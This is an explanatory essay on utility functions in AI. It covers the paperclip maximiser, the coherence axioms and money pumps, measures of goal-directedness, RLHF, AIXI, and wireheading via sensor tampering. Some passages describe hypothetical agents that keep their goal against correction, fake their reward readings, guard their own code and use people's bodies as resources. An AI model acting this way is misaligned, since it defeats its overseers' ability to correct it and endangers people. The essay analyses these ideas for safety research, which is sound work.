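# Can people build an AI with a real utility function and keep it from using humans as resources?

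## The question and the terms it needs

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Philosophers and AI researchers use the example to think about very capable machines whose goals leave people out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about superintelligence, meaning a mind far better than the best human minds at nearly everything. He first used it to argue that such a mind need not have humanlike motives, that its one goal could be arbitrary, and that it would resist anyone who tried to change that goal. He later used it to describe an accident in which a well-meaning team of programmers makes a mistake in the goal system, and the machine converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

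Bostrom reasoned that a machine with a single explicit goal judges every option by the goal it has at the time, including the option of changing that goal. If its goal is X, and switching to Y would make X less likely, it will keep X. This stability is dangerous when the goal is bad but a safeguard when the goal is philanthropic, and Bostrom counted the safeguard as a reason to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal. He added that people, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal at all, in which case the reasoning need not apply to them. Whether it applies to a given machine therefore depends on whether that machine has a single top goal.

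The sentence that people quote most often on the subject comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) he wrote that an AI need feel neither hatred nor affection for people to be a danger to them, since their bodies are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology, able to rearrange the matter of the solar system, which would have no need of robot armies or blackmail. MIRI's *The Problem* repeats the line and applies it to air, sunlight, water and food as well as bodies. (Why a machine with some unrelated goal would go after these things takes an argument about resources, and the slogan only hints at it.)

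According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky first mentioned the paperclip maximizer on a mailing list, and many readers took it for a story about a badly chosen instruction, in which someone asks an AI for paperclips and gets them. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the builders try to give the AI some other goal, but the process that produces the AI leaves it with one that looks senseless to them. Researchers call the task of choosing the right goal outer alignment, and the task of getting a chosen goal into a machine inner alignment. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic problem because it thinks developers are nowhere near being able to install any particular goal.

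This raises three questions, which can have different answers. Can a person give a machine a real utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes? Do present AI systems have one? If somebody built a machine that had one, could the builders limit it so that people are safe? Even if present systems have no utility function, a laboratory might still build one that does next year. Writing the function down would be bad for people if nobody knew how to limit the resulting machine. Humans are both the builders, who may not be able to write and install such a function, and the people whose bodies, land and energy the machine might use.

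The word "real" also needs defining. A fitted utility function is one that an observer finds to match a machine's choices. This is often possible if the choices satisfy certain axioms of consistency, but the function may not correspond to anything inside the machine. A coded utility function is a component that scores predicted outcomes, and its scores determine what the machine does. A utility function about the world is a coded one whose score depends on the actual state of the world. The paperclip story needs this last kind. If the score depended on the number in a stock database, the machine could get a high score by typing in a larger number without making any more paperclips.

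### The parts of an explicit maximiser

A maximiser is an agent that always takes the available action with the highest expected utility. The textbook design for one has five parts. Suppose a maximiser runs a paperclip factory.

The machine starts with observations, such as camera images, delivery notes and messages from suppliers. These go to the world model, which represents the present state of things and predicts what each action would lead to. The world model also includes things the machine can't currently see. If a lorry unloaded wire into a warehouse yesterday and the door is now shut, a decent world model still includes the wire, perhaps with a small probability that somebody has moved it.

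The planner then searches through possible actions or sequences of actions. For each one, the world model predicts a set of outcomes and their probabilities. The utility function assigns each outcome a number. The planner averages the numbers for each action, weighting them by probability, and picks the action with the highest average. The system then carries out that action, such as ordering wire or sending a signal to a motor. The world changes, new observations arrive, and the cycle starts again.

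In this layout, the world model contains the facts and the utility function contains the preferences. An engineer could in principle replace a function that counts paperclips with one that counts staples and leave the rest alone. The machine would be as clever as before but would make staples. A better world model makes the machine better at getting whatever the function scores, so progress in prediction does not by itself improve the goal.

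Chess programs come fairly close to the layout. The program observes the board, uses the rules to predict what each move leads to, searches through the moves, and ranks the positions it reaches by score. MIRI uses the program Stockfish as its example of goal-directed behaviour without humanlike feelings. Nothing the opponent does will make Stockfish play less hard, and if the opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another. Chess is a favourable case, though, because the rules are known and a win is easy to define.

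No machine could examine every possible action in the real world, and Yudkowsky allows for that in *Paperclip maximizer*. When a bounded paperclip maximizer has evaluated the consequences of any two actions, it only has to prefer the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

### One choice in numbers

Say the factory machine has two actions open to it. The safe action yields 10 paperclips for certain. The risky one has a 20% chance of yielding 100 and an 80% chance of yielding none. The general rule for the expected utility of an action *a* is

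EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

which means: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the action, and add up the results. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility, the safe action scores 1 × 10 = 10. The risky action scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20, and the maximiser takes it. In four cases out of five it ends up with nothing. The 20 is an average over the possibilities, and no single attempt ever produces 20 paperclips.

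The machine's choice can change for two reasons. New evidence might lead the world model to cut the chance of success from 20% to 5%. The risky action then scores 5, so the machine chooses the safe one. Or the utility function might be the square root of the number of paperclips, so that each extra paperclip adds less than the one before. The safe action then scores about 3.2 and the risky one 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the machine chooses the safe action even at the original odds.

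Small details of the utility function also matter. Yudkowsky defines the paperclip maximiser's utility as the number of paperclips times how long each lasts. If the ten safe paperclips would last ten years and the hundred risky ones only two, the safe action scores 100 paperclip-years and the risky one scores 0.2 × 200 = 40.

If the only wire for the risky batch is inside hospital equipment, the sums in the simple version, with one unit per paperclip, are still 20 and 10. The machine's world model may predict in complete detail what will happen to the patients, but they affect its choice only through their effect on the number of paperclips, for example if somebody is likely to come and stop the machine.

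### Utility, reward and value

Much of today's AI is trained with reinforcement learning, which means letting a system act and scoring what it does. People often mistake the numbers used in reinforcement learning for utilities.

A reward is a number given during training that changes the system's future behaviour. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard aim as finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Murphy calls this an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, which suggests that reward and utility are the same thing. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against that reading in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. A utility function expresses how good outcomes are relative to one another, whereas Turner says a reward changes the network. If a trainer rewards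 a robot for picking up trash, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the pick-up, such as recognising trash, going towards it and putting it away, and none of these has to be about reward.

The two views can be reconciled. Murphy's principle describes the designer's problem, which is to find a policy that scores well, while Turner's point concerns the system that results. After training, the trash robot can carry on as before without a reward signal, whereas a planner that has lost its coded utility function has no basis for choosing. Turner also predicted that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that care about reward above all. That is a claim about what training tends to produce, and it could be false for particular systems without affecting the distinction.

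The value function is a forecast of future reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as the expected discounted return from a given state under a given policy, where "discounted" means that later rewards count for less. Suppose a machine gets no reward for walking to the wire store and a reward of 10 one step later, when it makes its paperclips. If a one-step delay cuts a reward to nine tenths, the starting position has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under a policy that drops the wire half the time and then earns nothing, the same position has a value of 4.5. So the value depends on what the agent will do next, and the forecast can be wrong. A chess program may rate a position highly and then lose from it, which makes the rating a bad forecast but doesn't change what counts as winning.

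Reinforcement learning does not always produce a planner, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model-free system learns which actions are best directly from interaction, without a separate model of its surroundings. A model-based system also learns to estimate what each action leads to and what reward will follow, and it uses those estimates to plan, which makes it much closer to the five-part machine. If the planner picks actions by their predicted reward, the reward estimate functions as a coded utility function. Reward and utility then coincide because of how somebody built the planner, even though the two words have different meanings.

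### How developers train a language model

A language model is a large network that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) gives the objective as maximising the sum of log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), the logarithm of the probability of each token given all the tokens before it. If the text reads "a paperclip is a piece of bent wire" and the network gave "wire" a probability of 0.1, the adjustment raises that probability. The objective contains no term for whether the sentence is true, or for anything that happens after someone reads it.

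The result can continue any sort of text but makes an unreliable assistant. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual next stages. First, instruction fine-tuning adapts the model to the question-and-answer format. Then people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

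For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. It might give 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) calls this the de facto method wherever such verification is possible. With either source of reward, training reinforces behaviour that goes with higher rewards and suppresses behaviour that goes with lower ones, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy and each token it writes is an action. Value functions forecast future reward and help to guide the adjustments to the model.

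MIRI describes training on human feedback as teaching an AI to produce outputs that it predicts evaluators would rate highly. But the procedure only requires that the outputs score well, and the network may achieve this without predicting anyone's rating. Developers choose the text, the comparisons and the checks, but they do not write a component into the network that scores states of the world, and they cannot tell from the training procedure whether something that does the same job has formed there. MIRI describes this by saying that modern AIs are "grown" rather than designed.

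Developers also build software around the finished network. Language-model agents are programs that let a model take actions such as running code or using a website, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they now use world models successfully. A working agent may therefore have some of a maximiser's parts in ordinary software, where an engineer can identify them, and any others in the network's parameters.

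## What counts as having a utility function

An engineer can look inside a program for a component that scores outcomes, but nobody can do that with a person, so economists and philosophers ask what pattern a person's choices must have for a utility function to match them. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. People who expect capable machines to be maximisers often cite their theorem, but it doesn't prove that they will be.

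### The theorem and its axioms

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option that leads to each of several outcomes with a known probability, and a sure thing is a lottery with only one outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out four axioms, or conditions on an agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. An agent with no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty breaks this axiom.
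- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone who likes Cardiff more than Bangkok and Bangkok more than Amsterdam must like Cardiff more than Amsterdam.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who crosses a road to pick up a $10 note accepts a tiny chance of death for a small gain.
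- *Independence*: if two lotteries share a part, with the same probability, only the parts that differ affect the ranking. Someone who prefers tea to coffee must prefer an even chance of tea or water to an even chance of coffee or water.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function exists whether or not anyone, including the agent, calculates it.

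A utility function describes an agent's choices compactly. With 100 possible outcomes, a list of the agent's choice in each pair would have 4,950 entries, while the utility function has only 100 numbers. Those numbers also determine the agent's choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over the outcomes.

People's choices can violate the axioms. Researchers have begun to test whether language models' choices do too (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026, *Sparks of Rationality*), but the best-known violation is a human one that the French economist Maurice Allais described in the 1950s. Suppose one ticket is drawn from 100 numbered tickets. A person can take $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. If both options are then changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing,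 many of the same people switch to the gamble, because they will probably win nothing either way and $2,500 is the better prize.

Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option the person takes, so independence requires the same answer both times. No set of utilities fits both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 × *u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500) + 0.01 × *u*($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Some philosophers conclude that people who switch are irrational, and others that rationality does not require independence.

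### Measuring a utility

An observer can also use lotteries to measure how much an agent prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok next and Cardiff highest. The ranking alone doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, the observer offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusts the odds until the traveller finds the two equally good. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

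The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. The observer could have given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok would get 4, still three quarters of the way up. Each number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, and neither is more correct. In general, if *u* fits an agent's preferences, so does *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

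The numbers therefore can't be compared between agents. If a paperclip maximiser assigns 1,000 to some outcome and a person assigns it 10, we can't conclude that the outcome matters more to the maximiser than to the person, because the two numbers are on unrelated scales.

Decision theorists also disagree about whether utilities measure anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes psychological realists, who think a person's utilities correspond to something real, such as strength of desire, and formalists, who think utilities are only a convenient way to represent preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views. If people can read a program's workings, they can sometimes tell whether its utilities correspond to something real inside it.

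### Money pumps

The usual reason for thinking that a capable machine would satisfy the axioms is that it would lose resources by breaking them. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it is willing to swap A for B and then B for C. Since it prefers A to C, it will also pay a dollar to swap C for A. It then has A again but one dollar less, and a trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* discusses a version without a trader, in which an agent with circular preferences chooses once from all three options. Whatever it picks, it would rather have had one of the others.

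Writers on AI safety developed this reasoning into the coherence argument. Its first premise is that, according to certain theorems, an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The next premise is that sufficiently advanced machines will not choose dominated strategies, and the conclusion is that people can represent such machines as expected utility maximisers.

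In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) found that none of the theorems cited for the opening premise proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose probabilities break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they constrain only the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments, not theorems, and they need extra assumptions about how the agent behaves. Thornley mainly disputes the requirement that preferences be complete.

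Thornley argues that an agent can lack a strict preference between two options in two different ways. It may be indifferent, as with two pots that each hold ten dollars, in which case it will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. For example, a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences, although it still has to do something when it faces the two options, and an observer could read a preference into whatever it does.

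An agent with gaps seems vulnerable to another money pump, which Thornley credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may swap them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then swap the album for the egg and end up a dollar poorer.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. It loses nothing by its own standards, since it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming,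 and it can work out what it would do at later steps.

### The case for and against completeness

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires all four axioms. Gustafsson argues that foresight defeats only the standard version of the pump, and that resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan, runs into trouble as an escape once someone spells out how it works. Thornley's policy resembles resoluteness, but under Thornley's assumptions it never requires the agent to choose an option it likes less than another available one. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if the case for completeness fails, they lack support too.

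Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* challenges Thornley's assumption that strict preferences are transitive. Doody starts from the modest principle that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible decision theory that respects this principle will violate transitivity for agents with incomplete preferences, which exposes them to money pumps again. If he is right, Thornley's proof doesn't apply to such agents.

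Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered Thornley in the comments on the post with a small theorem. It concerns an agent that can name, for any two possible worlds, the sum it would pay to move from one to the other. If nobody can pump money out of the agent, and it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, then it must demand payment to move from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles, which is not enough to give the agent a utility function. Shah granted that an agent that can put a price on every move already has complete preferences. By the end they disagreed mostly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

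Another critic, in a comment on *There are no coherence theorems*, called the completeness axiom reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and doesn't look foolish. The request is fair, and it now matters in practice because some designs for machines that accept being switched off rely on incomplete preferences. Many philosophers, by contrast, hold that rationality doesn't require a judgement on every pair of options, though most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, want it to be possible to fill in the missing judgements without breaking the other axioms.

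Money pumps are a good argument against circular preferences. They are a weaker argument against gaps in preferences, since an agent with gaps can avoid the losses by remembering what it has turned down. An observer might not notice the gaps. An agent that swaps the egg and dollar for the album and then refuses the egg behaves, in that one sequence, just like an agent that ranks the album highest. A utility function would fit its behavior even though its preferences are incomplete.

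### Any behaviour maximises something

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs one of Shah's arguments from two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising some utility function does not show that a system's behaviour is goal-directed.

The function for the opening premise takes one line to write. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* an action:

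U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would in fact do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that scores 1 for whatever the agent does and no higher for any alternative. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, discusses Shah's example of a creature that only twitches. The creature perfectly maximises a function that scores 1 for each twitch. An agent caught in a money pump, which keeps paying to trade in a circle, also perfectly maximises a function if that function gives it a point for every dollar it pays. An observer can call those payments a loss only after deciding that the agent cares about how much money it has and not about the trading.

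The natural reply is that this function explains nothing, because it is as long as the behaviour it describes, and an observer must know what the agent will do in a new situation before filling in the function's value there. By contrast, "Stockfish tries to win" is short and helps to predict moves in positions no one has seen before. On this view, a utility function explains a system well when it is much simpler than the system's behaviour and still predicts choices that weren't used to fit it.

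That reply makes the question empirical. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but claims that it omits an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour, and Grace argues that coherence creates a pressure towards such behaviour. Training is one plausible source of this pressure, since a system that developers score on later results will do badly if it wastes resources on circular trades. But that is an assumption about how people train AI, and it doesn't follow from the axioms. Shah also thinks there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will be goal-directed, and denies only that the theorems alone can establish it.

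### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. The paper measures how much it helps, using maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares a prediction based on a utility function with a random guess.

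Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and it goes towards it 80% of the time. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. From this function the researchers build a family of predictions, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). The number β stands for competence: at 0 the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more and more reliably. They then choose the β that best predicts the real mouse. For a single decision with *n* possible actions,

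MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(action)] − log(1/*n*)

where E is the average over what the mouse really does. The best β here gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random guess gets log 0.5, about −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding it so reliably is no accident either.

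Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, which is appropriate because the unit of utility is arbitrary. The score is 0 for anything the agent's actions cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness towards outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and leave actions out of the utility function, because otherwise every agent that behaves predictably would get the top score. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would give little insight. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as another remedy.

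"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also tests MEG on a small grid world where an agent must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As the goal area grew, an optimal agent's MEG for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score stayed high when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the official one predicted its path better.

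MEG meets only part of the demand for new predictions. It scores a utility function on the situations the agent actually encounters, so two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different places. An agent may also pursue something nobody thought to measure. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score is a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that there is none.

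Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If a black hole replaced the cheese and every path ended in it, random wandering would look the same as pursuit. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but a good fit can still be informative. A model in which the mouse wants cheese predicts where it will go if someone moves the cheese, which a list of its past movements can't do.

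More recent work also looks inside the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Its method therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes, which read information from a network's internal states.

### A thermostat, a chess program and a person

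These results are a reason to distinguish the three senses of "having a utility function": fitted, coded and about the world. A fitted utility function always exists in the trivial form, but it is useful only when it is simple and predicts well. Finding a coded one requires some knowledge of how the machine works. The forum post *Autonomy, utility, and desire; against consequentialism in AI design* similarly distinguishes the desires an agent represents internally from the goals an observer infers from its actions. It disputes the argument that all agents have utility functions because a utility function can describe any behaviour.

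A function that gives higher scores to rooms nearer 20 degrees fits the behaviour of a thermostat set to 20 degrees well, and would also do very well on a measure like MEG. But the thermostat may contain only a strip of metal that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit. It doesn't predict what the heating will do or compare possible outcomes, so it has no coded utility function, and therefore none about the world. If somebody holds a candle under the thermostat, the heating can stay off while the room freezes. The function for room temperature then predicts the thermostat's behaviour wrongly, and a function for the strip's temperature predicts it better.

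A typical chess program has a fitted utility function, because we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to win. It also has a coded one, the scores it uses to rank positions. Those scores depend on the board in its memory. Deleting the opponent's queen from memory makes the score jump, but taking the queen off a wooden board doesn't change it. This is usually harmless, because the game in memory is the one that matters. It is a problem for a machine that is supposed to make real paperclips, because the paperclips that matter are outside its memory.

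People are the hardest of the three cases. Economists use expected utility to explain, predict and prescribe choices (Stefánsson, *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*), but Allais found that people often depart from it, so a utility function fitted to a person's choices is approximate at best. Realists and formalists disagree about whether a person has anything like a coded one. Yet people care about the world and not just about their evidence of it. A parent who wants a child to be safe would not accept a false but convincing report of safety. Caring about the real world therefore doesn't seem to require a neat utility function. A coded utility function like the chess program's also doesn't guarantee that the machine's scores track the real world.

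In 2012, a LessWrong commenter drew a related distinction between the utility that economists use to predict people, not very accurately, and the utility inside a program, which is a mathematical function of a description of the world. The commenter argued that the description refers to real things only because people read it that way, and that a powerful program maximising such a function would end up tampering with the function's inputs. The commenter also said that nobody knows how to build a maximiser of the economists' kind of utility. For an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about, the commenter thought such a machine was probably logically impossible or would at least require major advances in philosophy.

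Another reader asked for the argument behind the impossibility claim, but the comment itself contains none. The claim can't be true of fitted utility functions, since every agent trivially maximises one. It is more plausible as a doubt about combining the other two senses, that is, about whether people can write into a machine a function whose scores depend on real paperclips or real people rather than on the machine's description of them.

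## Whether anyone could write a utility function about the real world

A utility function is easy to write for some goals. The rules of chess define a win, so a programmer can write a function that returns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Go works the same way. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) puts chess in a class of environments that the designer knows completely, so the designer can program the whole world model in advance and write the utility function in terms of it.

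Programs for both games also need a way to rate unfinished positions. Engineers wrote one by hand for Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, while the Go program AlphaGo used a neural network. Both ratings are only predictions of the final result, which the rules of the game define.

Designers know something about the physical world too, but far too little to program a complete model of it. Suppose the builder of the paperclip machine tries to write "the number of paperclips in existence" as code. The output is a number, but the input is much less clear. Nobody can pass the world itself to a function, so the function has to work on either the machine's sensor readings or its world model.

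### Scoring what the sensors report

The builder might write a program that counts the paperclips in camera images. When the camera turns from a full bin to the wire-bending machine, the count drops from 5,000 to 0, although every paperclip is still in the bin. The function has no equivalent of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. A machine that maximised this count would score well by keeping its camera on a heap of paperclips, and it would lose points whenever it turned the camera away to make more.

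Letting the function use earlier images helps only a little. To work out whether yesterday's paperclips are still in the bin or were taken away on a lorry, the function has to infer the state of the world from the images, so it is scoring a model of the world instead of the images. The code also depends on particular sensors, so a sharper camera or a new laser scanner could make its counts meaningless. And the builder has to know in advance what success looks like in the camera's images.

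False data are a more serious problem, because a good enough picture of paperclips scores as well as real paperclips. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and runs any program the agent gives it. An agent that maximises reward can program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

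Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and *r* the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

*p* > 1/(2 − *r*)

An agent that gets half the maximum reward from honest work switches by the time it is two-thirds sure of the box, and one that gets 90% switches by the time it is about 91% sure. If the box is real, exploration can make the agent sure enough to switch, so a high reward for honest work only delays the switch. Researchers call this behaviour wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centres.

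Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would use the box as well: one whose coded goal is a test on its observations, and one that scores points for predicting its observations correctly. The predictor would feed itself an easy sequence. An agent that scores points for learning about its environment would not use the box consistently, since the box hides the things it could learn about. (These are arguments in formal dress and not all complete proofs, as Hibbard points out.)

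A machine that feeds itself false readings may not be harmless. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can change. In a simplified case, the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because the box already gives it the maximum reward and only a change to its code could stop that.

### AIXI has a reward signal and no view of the world

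The best-known mathematical model of an all-purpose maximiser is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that might be producing these inputs and discards the programs that contradict its history so far. It gives each remaining program *q* a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that short explanations count for more. Then it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

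Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × R(*q*, *a*)

where R(*q*, *a*) is the total reward that *q* predicts if AIXI does *a* and follows the same rule afterwards. Suppose only two programs are left, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one has four times the weight. If it predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and the longer one predicts 0, the expected reward for pulling the lever is 0.8.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI under this weighting. But AIXI is not computable, so no computer can run it. Theorists use it as an ideal for comparison.

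AIXI therefore has a precise objective, but not a utility function about the world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) says that AIXI natively models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains why a builder can't just replace the reward with a count of diamonds or paperclips. The builder knows that a program's outputs are predictions of AIXI's inputs. The program may also contain a detailed model of the factory, but there is no general rule for finding that model or counting anything in it. If the builder asks for webcam pictures of diamonds, AIXI will arrange to receive those pictures, whether or not they show real diamonds.

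Wyeth and Hutter extended AIXI to utility functions over its whole history of actions and observations, which gives the builder more freedom. For example, the function could give no credit for images that arrive after the machine has covered its camera. But the builder still has to describe success, and foresee every trick, in terms of actions and sensor readings.

Some of AIXI's programs stop predicting after a finite number of steps, so anyone writing a utility function must also decide how to value histories that break off. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of one action that gives a reward of 1 at every step and another that gives 2 but ends the interaction half the time. If the weight on rewards halves at each step and a history that has ended earns nothing more, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. This treats the missing predictions as a chance of death, but Wyeth and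 Hutter find it just as natural to treat them as ignorance about what comes next.

Part of the wireheading problem has a solution. A reward-maximiser predicts its future reward signal, so it gains from any plan that raises the signal. An observation-utility maximiser, designed by Daniel Dewey, applies its current utility function to the observations it predicts, so it gives a plan no credit for replacing that function with one that always returns the maximum. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a reward-maximiser keeps working against one safeguard after another, and that this design removes that problem. But the design doesn't help if the function only counts pictures, because false pictures still score well.

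### Scoring the world model

The alternative is to score the states in the machine's world model. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two designs in a pair of formulas:

reward agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) × B(*r* | *s*) × *r*

utility agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

B stands for the agent's own probabilities, *s* for a state of the world, *r* for the reward it will observe and *u* for its utility function. Suppose the factory machine can work all day, which yields 100 paperclips and a counter reading of 100, or tamper with the counter, which yields 10 paperclips and a reading of 1,000. If the reading is its reward, the reward agent tampers. The utility agent works, because its formula doesn't include the reading and it compares only 100 paperclips with 10.

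Hibbard proposed building the utility function in two steps. The machine first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and the function then scores the states of that model. Hibbard's illustration is his dogs. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his mental model of them and not from anything he can see. In symbols, for a history *h*, a model *q* and the possible hidden states *z*,

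*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

The factory machine might think there is a 95% chance that 5,000 paperclips are still behind the warehouse door and a 5% chance that thieves took them all. It would then count the warehouse as 4,750 paperclips whether or not a camera was pointing at it, which gives the machine object permanence.

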